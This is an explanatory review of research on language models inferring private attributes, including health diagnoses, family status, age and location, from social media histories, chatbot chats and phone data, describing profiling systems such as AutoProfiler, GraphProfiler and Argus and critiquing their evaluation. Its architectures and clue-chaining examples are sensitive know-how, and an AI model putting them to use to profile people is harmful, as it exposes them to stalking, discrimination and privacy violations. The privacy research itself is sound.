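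The case for refusing is that the person who wrote the posts isn't there to object. They may never learn that someone guessed at their illness or marriage, and a wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one. Refusing also removes the convenience that language models introduced, so a curious employer would have to spend an evening reading the posts.

But the same request has good uses. People may want to know what their old posts reveal before deciding which to delete. The rewriting tool that Yan and colleagues built asks a model to guess a personal attribute and explain its reasoning, then changes the words that revealed the attribute. A model that always refused would block this defense as well as the attack. Researchers also couldn't use it to measure the risk, and platforms couldn't use it to identify children among their users.

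A model usually can't determine whose posts it has been given. The text is the same whether the author or an ex-husband pastes it in, and anyone can claim to be the author. Providers, however, can look across conversations. A user who submits 5,000 people's histories is not checking their own privacy, and a provider could block that account without refusing everyone else. This wouldn't catch a stalker, who needs only one profile. In that case, a provider has to choose between inconveniencing honest users and occasionally helping a dangerous one, and the choice should depend on the attribute. Refusing prevents little harm when the attribute is a stranger's age, but could prevent a great deal when it is a diagnosis or a pregnancy.

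Refusals also work only where the provider controls the model. Anyone can download Llama 2, which refused nothing in 2023, and run it on their own computer, where nobody enforces a usage policy or monitors the requests. Llama 2 was much less accurate than GPT-4, so refusals by the leading models would still have made profiling less reliable at the time, but they offer less protection as freely available models improve.

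## Reading whole posting histories: AutoProfiler, GraphProfiler and SopriBench

The PersonalReddit profiles held about 11 comments each, as many as a very active Reddit user writes in two days. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, collected everything that 250 such users posted in the first five months of 2024. They averaged 857 posts and comments each, or about 36,000 words. A history that long contains many more clues but is much harder to read.

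Most posts in a posting history have nothing to do with who the writer is. The rest usually only hint at it, because people avoid stating personal details on pseudonymous accounts. People also contradict themselves. Du and colleagues give the example of someone who discusses life in Seattle like a local but has never lived there.

Long posting histories also cause errors. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) describes a system that measures how much people expose about themselves on social media. The system missed 25 facts across 14 participants, and 20 of them were in the longest profile (114,000 tokens).

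Models also tend to miss changes in a person over a long posting history. *SocialPersona* (2026) asked models to sort a person's interests into stable and recent ones. The models put 70–90% of their answers in the stable group, regardless of what the dates of the posts showed. For one traveller, GPT-5.4 correctly listed the Netherlands as a recent topic but put Amsterdam among the stable ones. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), which supplies posts in order, found that models have difficulty both recognizing new interests and dropping old ones. Both tests cover only interests, but the same weakness could be more harmful when models infer family situation. Someone might mention a husband for four years and then an ex-husband twice, and a model that relies on the number of mentions would call them married.

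### SynthPAI, an invented Reddit

To compare methods, researchers need posts by people whose personal attributes they know. They can rarely share real posts labeled with these attributes, because privacy law protects this kind of information. Staab and colleagues never released PersonalReddit, so nobody else can test a method on it. Yukhymenko and colleagues built SynthPAI in 2024 to fill this gap, and *Beyond PII* (2025) still called it the only public dataset for the task.

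GPT-4 first wrote 300 profiles, each with the eight PersonalReddit attributes and a description of how the person writes. An agent then played each person on an imitation of Reddit. The agents chose threads that would interest that person and took turns replying, mostly near the top of a thread or in conversations they had joined. They were told to reflect the profile strongly without stating the attributes. Some could also disagree, since chat models otherwise agree with almost everyone. This produced 103 threads with 7,823 comments, about 26 per person.

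GPT-4 labeled the attributes a reader could infer from each comment, and a human reviewed all the comments and corrected the labels. The researchers kept only the labels that matched the profile, which left 1,110. This makes the ground truth more reliable than PersonalReddit's, but SynthPAI still includes only attributes that a reader inferred.

The researchers showed 40 people single comments from SynthPAI and Reddit to test whether the synthetic ones were realistic. The participants told them apart 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. I think this is weak evidence that the comments are realistic, because participants called 81% of all comments human and half of the SynthPAI comments are under 70 characters. It's hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote one short sentence, and the test didn't include whole histories.

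GPT-4 inferred 76% of the SynthPAI attributes correctly, nearly 10 points lower than on PersonalReddit. Its accuracy was about 9 points lower for age, at 69.4%, and about 12 points lower for relationship status, at 79.2%. One reason is that real people sometimes state their age or location outright, which the agents were told not to do.

### How AutoProfiler divides the work

Du and colleagues based their system, AutoProfiler, on the way investigators profile an unknown offender. It consists of four agents:

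- The Retriever downloads posts from the account in batches of ten.
- The Extractor looks for personal facts in the batch. It records each fact with its type, value, supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5, and can suggest up to three values if it is unsure.
- The Summarizer merges these records into the existing profile, removes duplicates and tries to resolve contradictions.
- The Strategist decides whether to fetch more posts, analyze them, recheck the profile or stop.

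The Extractor keeps only the text it is currently working on, while the Strategist and Summarizer keep a compact record of the facts found so far. This lets the system process more than 1,500 comments from one person without exceeding the amount of text a model can read at once. However, the system can combine two weak clues from different months only if the Extractor recorded the first one.

AutoProfiler doesn't need a list of attributes to look for, unlike the single prompt that Staab and colleagues used. In one example, a user worries about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, and its Extractor treats this as a clue to the user's height. With GPT-4, the system found an average of 86 facts per Reddit user. The number rose from about 28 for users with fewer than 300 comments to 99 for those with more than 800.

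Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 inferences, and counted an inference as correct only if both agreed. Every inference with a confidence score of 4 or 5 passed, and these made up 98% of the total. At a score of 3, 93% passed. (Lower scores were so rare that a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two of them.)

The 100% pass rate means that every inference seemed right to two people who had already seen the answer, not that every inference was true. The researchers couldn't check that, because they knew nothing about the users except what was in the posts. The PersonalReddit labellers had the harder job of coming up with the answers themselves. The check also doesn't measure how many facts AutoProfiler missed.

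Du and colleagues had better ground truth on Twitter, where they profiled 100 PhD students and 20 privacy researchers who post under their real names. They masked names, places, organizations and numbers in the tweets, then compared the inferences with the people's homepages and professional profiles. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time for the students and 88% for the researchers. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 91% and 90%. Academic homepages usually list jobs and degrees rather than marriages or illnesses, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models infer more private facts.

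Splitting the work among four agents seemed to help. GPT-4 tried to name the owners of the 100 most-followed individual Twitter accounts from their inferred profiles alone. It succeeded 92% of the time when all four agents had worked on the profile and 72% when only the Extractor had. The full system cost 59 cents per person, compared with 23 cents for the Extractor alone.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 flagged none of AutoProfiler's requests as unsafe, Claude 3 flagged 2.3% and Gemini 1.5 flagged 8.4%. Users could still get an answer when a request was flagged.

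### Do people who share secrets hide who they are?

Sensitive facts, such as those about health, money or family, made up 56.2% of what AutoProfiler inferred about Reddit users. The other 43.8% were identifying facts, such as age, occupation or location. Fewer than 5% of the users revealed a direct identifier such as a name or phone number.

Du and colleagues scored each type of fact from 1 to 10 on how sensitive it is and on how easily it could identify someone. They then averaged each score separately over each user's facts. Users with high average sensitivity had low average identifiability, and Du and colleagues conclude that people who disclose sensitive information tend to avoid sharing identifying details.

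This may well be true, since someone who writes about an illness has a good reason to hide where they live. But the averages would probably show the same pattern even if people took no such care. Suppose health facts score 9 for sensitivity and 2 for identifiability, and location facts score the reverse. A user with eight health facts and two location facts averages 7.6 for sensitivity and 3.4 for identifiability. With two health facts and eight location facts, the averages swap. A user with 80 health facts and 20 location facts has the same averages as the first user, but reveals ten times as many location facts. The averages depend only on the mix of facts, so they can't show that people who reveal more sensitive facts reveal fewer identifying ones.

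The most identifiable users had also revealed sensitive facts. The researchers searched LinkedIn for matches to the ten users with the highest identifiability scores. Using only location, occupation, education and gender, they narrowed each user down to five or fewer profiles, and one to a single profile. AutoProfiler had also inferred that user's marital status and a past family trauma.

### GraphProfiler and the posts behind an inference

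A person who learns that a model can infer their age from 800 comments will want to know which comments to change. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, built a system that traces each inference back to particular posts. It works in five steps:

1. It saves each post as a separate numbered file.
2. A model reads the posts and extracts entities, such as "college student" or "limited income", and the relationships between them. Each one keeps a link to the posts it came from. Together they form a graph, a network of linked facts about one person.
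3. The system groups closely connected entities and writes a summary of each group.
4. It asks about each attribute in a separate query, which retrieves only the relevant part of the graph. The query for age, for example, looks for school timelines, career stage and parenthood. The model replies with a value, a confidence score, a short explanation and the graph records it relied on.
5. The system follows the links from those records back to the original posts.

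In one example from SynthPAI, a user jokes about counting every yuan spent on essentials, and elsewhere mentions studying, part-time gigs and hobbies that cost too much. The user doesn't state an income in any of the posts, but GraphProfiler infers that it is low. The answer changed to "medium" when Khan and colleagues deleted the posts GraphProfiler had cited and rebuilt the graph, but stayed "low" when they deleted the same number of random posts instead.

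The comparison of GraphProfiler with AutoProfiler and the single prompt used GPT-4o for all three, so any difference in the results should come from the methods rather than the models. GPT-4o was already two years old at the time.

For real histories, they used PANDORA, a dataset of more than 10,000 Reddit users and 17 million comments. Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (*PANDORA Talks*, 2020) took ages and genders mainly from flairs, the short descriptions that users display beside their names in some subreddits. Most users were included because they had reported a personality test result. Introverts outnumber extraverts by about seven to two, and the average age is under 26. Gjurković and colleagues warn that the sample may not represent Reddit users and certainly doesn't represent the general population.

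Khan and colleagues kept 208 of these users, with 93,591 comments (an average of 450 each). They removed comments flagged as stating the writer's age or sex outright, so the test measures inference more than the ability to find self-disclosures. GraphProfiler was right 80.8% of the time for age and 88.5% for sex.

| Method | SynthPAI, eight attributes | PANDORA, age and sex | PANDORA users processed |
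|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 88.7% | 92.1% | 201 of 208 |
| AutoProfiler | 88.3% | 57.0% | 144 of 208 |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7% | 84.6% | 208 of 208 |

The single prompt, the simplest method, scored highest on both datasets. On PANDORA, it failed for seven users because their histories were too long for GPT-4o, but it still scored 7.5 points higher than GraphProfiler. A model that accepts longer inputs could avoid those failures. AutoProfiler failed mostly on the longest histories, even though Du and colleagues had designed it for them. Among the 143 users for whom all three methods gave answers, the single prompt scored 94.8%, GraphProfiler 85.3% and AutoProfiler 82.2%.

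Du and colleagues reported that AutoProfiler did much better than a single prompt on SynthPAI. With GPT-4, for example, it scored 80.6% on age, against 69.4% for the single prompt. However, their single-prompt figures match those of Yukhymenko and colleagues to the decimal place on all eight attributes. Du and colleagues may have copied these figures instead of rerunning the test, in which case differences in scoring or in the version of GPT-4 could account for some of the gain. The gain disappeared in the comparison by Khan and colleagues, which scored every method the same way.

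The 80.8% for age also depends on lenient scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it was close to the labelled age or gave a range that included it. The label itself might be out of date, since people don't always update the age in their flair.

### What happens when the cited posts are gone

GraphProfiler cited very few of a user's posts for each inference. On PANDORA, the median was 2.6% for age and 3.1% for sex, or 12 to 14 comments in a history of 450. Khan and colleagues then tested whether the cited posts were the ones that revealed this information.

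GPT-4o first received only the cited posts, without the graph or the rest of the history. It inferred 51.9% of the attributes correctly, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts by the same person. Guessing someone's sex at random would be right about half the time, so the model must usually have declined to answer when it had only random posts. Even so, the cited posts clearly contained much more information than the random ones.

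They then did the reverse with 30 users whose attributes GraphProfiler had inferred correctly, deleting the cited posts and running it again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3%. Deleting the same number of random posts lowered it to 88.3%. A random 3% of someone's comments is unlikely to matter much, so most of that second drop probably reflects inconsistency between runs. The fairer estimate of the cited posts' contribution is therefore the 15-point difference between the two results, rather than the full 27 points.

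Deleting the dozen most revealing comments still left nearly three quarters of the inferences intact, because other comments contained similar clues. For people who want to clean up an old account, Khan and colleagues suggest repeated rounds of deletion or rewriting, with a new check after each.

It also isn't clear that the graph is necessary. The study didn't compare GraphProfiler with a system that searches the posts for relevant passages and cites them, which would be easier to build. Constructing the graph took nearly three minutes for a typical SynthPAI user, who had only a couple of dozen short comments.

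### SopriBench and the Argus agent

Real accounts also contain photographs, and a caption may reveal something only when read with a picture from another post. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SopriBench to test this kind of inference. The benchmark contains 50 synthetic users with 500 posts and 1,569 images.

The researchers first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle app. They recorded patterns, such as a commute that appears in several posts, without copying their content. Gemini 3.1 Pro then invented characters, each with 28 attributes, including health condition, marital status and family members. For each character, it planned which attributes the posts would leak and how, then wrote ten posts. An image model illustrated the posts, and seven people corrected the pictures.

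The posts leak 781 attributes. SopriBench labels 8.0% of them as explicit, 28.6% as implicit in a single post and 63.4% as visible only across posts, but under a separate set of difficulty labels, 50.7% require several posts. The researchers chose this mix, and they state that SopriBench isn't meant to estimate how common such leaks are on real platforms.

Peng and colleagues also built an agent called Argus, which uses several 2026 models, mainly GPT-5.5. It skims all the posts, proposes hypotheses about the person, and picks one to investigate. It then chooses a suitable tool, such as a map search or a program that reads text in images, and checks whether the result supports the hypothesis. If the support is strong enough, Argus can use the hypothesis as evidence for later ones. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, Argus drops it. Otherwise, the hypothesis stays open until new evidence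 turns up.

In one case, a photo shows the name of a residential community, but several cities have communities with that name, so Argus doesn't choose a city yet. A later picture shows a district name in small print and a notice about property-management fees. The district identifies the city, and photos found online match the first picture. The fee notice suggests that the person lives there rather than visiting. A simpler agent with the same tools noticed both clues but didn't connect them.

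### Scoring how much an inference exposes

Plain accuracy treats a correct guess of someone's country and a correct guess of their street as equally good. Peng and colleagues therefore use a Privacy Exposure Score (PES), which gives more credit for precise answers and for sensitive facts:

PES = (g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Each attribute has a granularity g from 0 (wrong or missing) to 1 (as precise as possible), and a sensitivity s from 1 (public) to 5 (likely to cause serious harm if exposed). Sensitivity depends on the value as well as the attribute, so "undercover police officer" scores higher than "teacher".

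The table shows an invented user with three leaked attributes and the answers of two systems.

| Attribute | Sensitivity | System A | Granularity | System B | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3 | right city only | 0.5 | exact address | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 5 | exact | 1 | missed | 0 |
| Occupation | 2 | wrong | 0 | exact | 1 |

System A scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 6.5 out of 10, for a PES of 0.65. System B scores 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, for a PES of 0.50. Both have an accuracy of 2/3, but system A has the higher PES because it found the diagnosis.

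Argus scored 0.55 on SopriBench, compared with 0.44 for the simpler agent. The gain was largest for attributes that required several posts, where the score rose from 0.39 to 0.56. Argus made about six times as many model calls and took almost twice as long, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. A model that read only the posts' text scored 0.22, which suggests that much of the planned leakage was in the images.

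When the researchers removed the verification step, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.74 but PES fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Without verification, Argus made more guesses, and more of them were vaguely right. Accuracy and PES, like the PersonalReddit score, don't penalize a system for inventing facts that the posts don't reveal. Verification should prevent some of these false claims, so judging it by these scores may underestimate its value.

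### What synthetic users can and can't show

Synthetic datasets let researchers compare methods on the same posts without exposing anyone, and the correct answers are known from the start. Some comparisons can also give the same results as on real posts. When Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models on SynthPAI, larger models did better and GPT-4 came first, as on real Reddit comments.

The comparison by Khan and colleagues is a reason not to go further than that. The three methods were within two points of each other on SynthPAI but 35 points apart on real histories, mainly because AutoProfiler couldn't finish the longest ones. This problem didn't show up on SynthPAI, which has about 26 short comments per person.

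Each SynthPAI user also has one fixed age and relationship status, so a model can ignore dates without losing accuracy. Inconsistent behaviour is rarer too, because the agents were told to stick to their profiles.

As with the simulated chatbot users, stereotypes that models share may make the task artificially easy. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) notes that populations generated entirely by language models can reproduce stereotypes, underrepresent some groups and vary too little. If one model writes every nurse as a woman and another predicts that every nurse is a woman, the second will score perfectly on the synthetic data but be wrong about every real male nurse. This risk is especially serious for health, because SynthPAI has no health labels and SopriBench relies on posts that Gemini generated, which may differ from what people with an illness actually write.

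*Social-HUMINT* instead asked 14 real people to rate inferences about themselves from 0 to 5. They gave 239 of the 252 inferences a 4 or 5. Two participants accounted for 11 of the 13 lower ratings. The paper attributes this to gaps in how those two people see themselves, but the system may have misjudged them. People also tend to agree with vague descriptions of themselves, and a third of the ratings were for topics of conversation. Answers to a factual question such as "Do you have children?" would be much harder to dispute.

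## Inferring diagnoses: from Facebook posts matched to medical records to language models

No dataset described so far contains a doctor's diagnosis. PersonalReddit used human readers' judgments as ground truth, but these are a poor guide to health because a writer can sound depressed without being ill. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) compared posts with medical records instead. It came out three years before ChatGPT, but few later studies have had ground truth as good.

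### Facebook posts matched to medical records

The researchers asked adult patients of an urban health system at the University of Pennsylvania to share their Facebook history and medical records. They kept the 999 people who had written at least 500 words of status updates. These patients had posted nearly 950,000 updates, or about 20 million words, over as much as five years. The researchers grouped the diagnosis codes in the records into 21 categories with at least 30 patients each.

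The researchers then turned each person's updates into 700 numbers. Two hundred measured how much the person wrote about each of 200 topics, which a program had found by grouping words that tend to occur together. The other 500 recorded how often the person used particular words and word pairs, chosen for their link to the condition. For each condition, the researchers trained one model on these numbers, a second on age, sex and race, and a third on both. They trained on nine tenths of the patients and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times so that each patient was in the test group once.

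They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. If you pick one patient with diabetes and one without at random, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher score to the one with diabetes. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. An AUC of 0.74 means that the model ranks 74% of such pairs correctly, not that 74% of its diagnoses are right. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the condition is, so it is useful for comparing models but little help in judging how far to trust a single prediction.

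Facebook language predicted all 21 categories better than chance. Adding language to demographics improved prediction for 18 of them, and language alone predicted 10 better than demographics alone. The table shows the conditions that Merchant and colleagues single out for the largest gains over demographics.

| Condition | Patients who had it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (women only) | 323 | 0.79 |
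| Diabetes | 49 | 0.74 |
| Anxiety | 122 | 0.66 |
| Depression | 149 | 0.64 |
| Psychoses | 73 | 0.58 |

A prediction can improve greatly on demographics and still be weak. The researchers call an AUC of 0.65 or more strong, and the result for depression falls just short of that. The result for psychoses is not much better than chance. The diabetes result is more impressive, because body-mass index, a standard risk factor, reached an AUC of only 0.64 in the same patients.

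Some of the words that predicted a diagnosis have an obvious connection to it. People with a record of alcohol abuse used "drink", "drunk" and "bottle" more often. Depression was associated with words for physical complaints ("stomach", "head", "hurt") and with "pain", "crying" and "tears". Hostile language was a marker of both drug abuse and psychoses.

One surprising marker for diabetes was a topic made up of words like "god", "family" and "pray". The quarter of patients who used it most were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used it least, and the topic still helped to predict diabetes after the researchers accounted for age, sex and race. But the confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 3 to infinity, presumably because hardly anyone in the bottom quarter had diabetes. Merchant and colleagues warn that the link may be specific to their patients, 71% of whom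 were Black and 76% women. A model trained on these Philadelphia patients could wrongly flag people elsewhere who write about religion.

The study also mixes inference with self-disclosure, because the researchers used every post, including those about health and those written after the diagnosis. The model could use a patient's complaint about the price of insulin, for example.

### Depression before the diagnosis

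Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, had already avoided this problem for depression. They took 114 emergency patients with depression in their records and used only what each had posted before the diagnosis first appeared there. For each, they drew five patients without the diagnosis and used only their posts from before the same date. They excluded one person who had written too little, which left 683 patients.

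The model reached an AUC of 0.69. With posts from only the six months before the diagnosis, it reached 0.72 among the 307 people who had posted steadily enough. When the researchers excluded the last three months and used the six months before those, the AUC fell to 0.62. The model could therefore detect a weak signal about three months before doctors recorded the diagnosis.

People who were later diagnosed with depression used "I", "my" and "me" more often and wrote more about tears, loneliness and things they hated. The topic most strongly associated with a later diagnosis included the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery", which fits with people with depression visiting emergency departments more often. This association may also partly reflect frequent contact with doctors, who can only record depression in people they see.

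Eichstaedt and colleagues say their model identifies recorded depression diagnoses about as well as standard depression questionnaires do. The questionnaire figures come from another team's study of 1,551 elderly adults, so the comparison is loose. The comparison also depends on the records being right. Doctors often miss depression, and some of the model's false alarms may have been people who were depressed and had never told a doctor. Medical Xpress also points out that not every recorded diagnosis would be confirmed by a structured clinical interview, the gold standard.

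*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (2020) studied participants with clinically confirmed diagnoses. Its models could identify people with schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders from their Facebook activity more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalization.

*Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* (Guntuku, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) compared how each patient's language changed before a hospital visit with how it changed before a random date. Its model distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.64 for emergency visits and 0.70 for admissions. Because each patient served as their own control, a lasting trait such as being religious couldn't explain the difference.

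The posts the researchers paraphrase vary in how strongly they suggest the diagnosis. One patient couldn't sleep because of trouble that started when they lay down, and was hospitalized the next day with heart failure, which often makes it hard to breathe when lying flat. Another wrote of a heavy heart after a grandfather's death and came in three days later with breast pain. A third wrote about having a cheeseburger and fries 25 days before being admitted for angina, though many people eat cheeseburgers without having angina within a month. The researchers knew the diagnoses when they read these posts, which makes the connections look clearer than they would have at the time.

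### Asking a language model instead

All these models had to be trained on data from patients with known diagnoses. Chatbots don't need that training, but researchers disagreed until recently about whether they could infer diagnoses well. In *A Survey of Large Language Models in Mental Health Disorder Detection*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2025) still called direct classification by language models unreliable and noted that most researchers used them for supporting tasks such as labeling data.

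Newer results are much better, at least for a yes-or-no answer. Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, told the model it was a mental health expert, gave it one post and asked it to choose between "Depression" and "Non-depression". GPT-4o scored between 0.96 and 0.97 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored between 0.97 and 0.98. Both outperformed every classifier the researchers had trained on thousands of labeled posts.

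These scores are far higher than the 0.69 from Facebook, but the task was far easier. The depressive posts came from five mental health datasets, while the controls came from two Reddit forums, one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel and one where they confess to embarrassing mistakes. Someone who knew nothing about depression could sort most of these posts by subject. Half of the roughly 101,000 posts were controls, and the depressive half appears to include every post from the mental health datasets, even those labeled "anxiety" or "minimum" depression. The test shows that GPT-5.5 can recognize posts about mental distress, but not that it can identify a depressed person who posts about other subjects.

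Depression severity was harder to infer. Kim and colleagues used posts labelled with one of four grades, from minimum to severe. Their best system scored 58%, compared with about 27% for always giving the most common grade. It was a simple classifier trained on GPT-5.5's short summaries of each writer's mental state. The language model did considerably worse when asked for the grade directly, and often failed to put the posts in the right order. The labels may be part of the problem, since no obvious line separates mild from moderate depression in a single post.

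Scores for distinguishing depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder fell in between. GPT-5.5 scored roughly 0.83 to 0.90, depending on the measure and the condition, again ahead of the trained classifiers. Most of the classifiers confused depression with anxiety, while post-traumatic stress disorder was easier to recognize, possibly because people who have it mention the trauma. Some of the confusion arises because the illnesses themselves overlap. Ge and colleagues point out that anxiety and depression often occur together, and that the depressive phase of bipolar disorder looks much like ordinary depression. A person with both anxiety and depression has no single correct label, and one week of low mood in someone's posts can't show whether they also have manic phases.

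None of this requires a leading company's model. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, ran nine freely available models on their own hardware, so no provider could have refused the requests. They asked the models which of eight emotions, such as sadness, hopelessness or worthlessness, a Reddit post expressed. The best model had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the best model trained for this task.

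They then used it to score 469,692 posts from four mental health forums. Most emotions count for one point, hopelessness and worthlessness for two each, and suicidal intent for three. A total of seven or more means "severe depression". About 43% of the posts in r/depression reached that level, compared with about 3% in r/anxiety.

A person can easily score seven points without being severely depressed. Someone who writes on the night of a divorce that they feel sad, lonely, empty, hopeless and worthless scores exactly seven. Doctors would want to know whether these feelings had lasted for at least two weeks and how the person was sleeping, eating and coping. Gulino and Petrucci had no clinical information about the writers, so they couldn't check whether people with higher scores were more severely ill.

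### When the diagnosis is the user's own word

Researchers rarely have access to medical records, so they label posts in other ways. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, reviewed 92 studies and found several methods. Clinicians can read and grade the posts, but this is slow and expensive. A language model can label them instead, but then a high score may only mean that the model being tested agrees with the model that did the labeling. The cheapest way to get human labels is to search for posts in which people disclose their own diagnoses.

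Such a statement may be false, a joke or a self-diagnosis. A careful search can remove many of these cases, but the people who remain aren't typical of everyone with the illness, because they were willing to announce it in public. Customs around this also differ between forums and groups of people. The dataset leaves out people who hide a diagnosis from colleagues and family, and they are the ones whose privacy an inference would violate.

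Deleting the announcement of a diagnosis doesn't remove every clue to it. Suppose a user writes "I was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2021", and the researchers remove that sentence before testing a model. The user's other posts may still mention lithium, a psychiatrist and a week in hospital. The model can then get the answer right by recognizing talk of treatment, but it might not detect the illness in someone who doesn't yet know they have it.

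The comparison group also causes errors, because researchers usually assume that people who never mention depression don't have it. If 100 out of 1,000 such people are in fact depressed, a perfect model will flag all 100, and each will count as a false positive.

A questionnaire avoids some of this because everyone in the study answers the same questions. *DepressLLM* (2025) scores models against the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, though it uses personal narratives instead of social media posts. It reports results for two cutoffs, 5 and 10. Someone who scores 7 counts as depressed only under the lower cutoff, so the label still depends on which cutoff the researchers choose.

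### How ordinary details point to a condition

Practical needs can be much more specific clues than mood, which many things affect. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, studied these clues in messages that AI assistants write for their users. They gave an assistant memories about an invented person, a few of which indicated a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then had to answer a routine message, such as a request for hotel preferences. A second model read only the reply and guessed what the sender might want to keep private.

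The table gives some of the clues that led to health conditions, along with other reasons why someone might mention them.

| Detail in the message | Condition | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate counts, a fridge for medication | Type 1 diabetes | A diet explains the counting, but not the fridge |
| Low-FODMAP food, no garlic or onion | Irritable bowel syndrome | Another bowel disease, or a guest who has one |
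| Low-sodium meals | High blood pressure | Heart or kidney disease, or general caution |
| Avoiding high-purine food, less red meat and alcohol | Gout | Kidney stones |
| Pasteurized food, no alcohol, an aisle seat | Pregnancy | A weakened immune system |
| A quiet room, blackout curtains, no caffeine after 3 pm | Insomnia | Shift work or a light sleeper |

FODMAPs are carbohydrates that some people digest badly. Hardly anyone has heard of them without having had bowel trouble or cooked for someone who has, so mentioning them is a strong clue to a bowel condition. "Low sodium" is a weak clue because doctors recommend it to so many people. Combinations help. Counting carbohydrates and keeping medicine cold together suggest diabetes, since someone who is only dieting has no need to keep medicine cold.

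When Huang and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol not to overshare, it never named the condition or other sensitive attribute, but the second model's first guess was still right in 21% of cases. A case counted if any of five replies revealed the attribute, and the researchers subtracted the correct guesses made when the assistant had no sensitive memories.

A person asking a cooking forum for a pasta sauce without garlic or onion leaves the same kind of clue, and a model reading the post has the same medical knowledge. But Huang and colleagues tested replies about invented people who all had the condition, so we can't calculate from their results how many of the people who ask for such a sauce have irritable bowel syndrome.

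### Conversations with chatbots, and what phones reveal

The highest score for inferring a diagnosis comes from chatbot conversations. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.4's first guess about a person's current or past mental health conditions was correct 94.9% of the time. The model made a guess in 234 of 240 conversations.

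The people were invented, but their profiles came from a large US health survey. Claude played each person and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. The researchers instructed Claude to treat personal information as private and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and guessed 21 attributes, using a method adapted from Staab and colleagues.

| Attribute | Conversations with a guess, out of 240 | First guess right |
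|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 234 | 94.9% |
| Marital status | 107 | 93.5% |
| Whether the person is a parent | 117 | 93.2% |
| Age | 113 | 86.7% |
| Level of depression | 206 | 72.8% |
| How often depressed | 152 | 50.7% |

As with Reddit posts, the model was better at identifying a problem than at judging how severe it was. Family situation and age came up in fewer than half of the conversations, but when they did, GPT-5.4 usually got them right.

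The 94.9% almost certainly overstates the risk in real conversations. Mental health conditions came up in 97.5% of the synthetic conversations but only 57.5% of the real counseling transcripts used for comparison. If GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on the real transcripts, it would identify the conditions of about 55% of the people. Two thirds of the profiles also belonged to people with moderate or serious distress, so "depression" or "anxiety" was a much safer guess than it would be for a random member of the public.

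The figure is even less informative about posts. A person who opens a chat because they haven't been feeling like themselves has already chosen the subject, and the chatbot keeps asking about it. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) makes a similar distinction between answers to specific questions and unprompted social media posts. People also write posts for an audience, which may include their boss. But strangers can read public posts, while a chat is normally visible only to the user and the company that runs the service.

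Phone data is a third kind of evidence. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had 465 people install an app that sent their current location and some of their photos, calendar entries and contacts to two freely available models from 2024. The app showed each person five inferences about themselves and asked whether each was true. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate.

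About 8.5% of the inferences concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. One was that a participant had a history of ADHD and was taking Concerta, a drug for it, which the participant confirmed. Participants knew whether the inferences about them were true, but some were easy to confirm because they referred to "you or someone close to you". The models also often got the date or the person wrong. For example, a calendar entry for a scan doesn't show whether the patient is the phone's owner or a daughter they are driving there. Radway and colleagues give accuracy figures only for all topics together, so the rate for health could be higher or lower.

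### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform with 10,000 users looks for a condition that 2% of them have. Its model finds 80% of the people who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

- 200 users have the condition. The model flags 160 of them and misses 40.
- 9,800 users don't have it. The model flags 980 of them.

That makes 1,140 flags, of which 160 are right. The precision is 14%, so about six out of seven flagged people don't have the condition. A flagged user is still seven times as likely to be ill as a random one. Precision is low because there are 49 healthy users for every ill one, so even a small error rate among the healthy users produces many false flags.

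The same model looks much better where the condition is common:

| Share of users with the condition | True flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1 in 6, as in the depression study | 1,333 | 833 | 62% |
| 50%, as in many test datasets | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

A company could therefore test its model on a balanced dataset, truthfully advertise that 89% of its flags are right, and sell it to a buyer who will find that only 14% are. As with the invented ADHD accounts, the problem doesn't show up in the model's accuracy. At a prevalence of 2%, flagging nobody would be 98% accurate, compared with 89.8% for the model in the example. Eichstaedt puts the accuracy of flagging nobody in his Facebook sample at 85% in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*.

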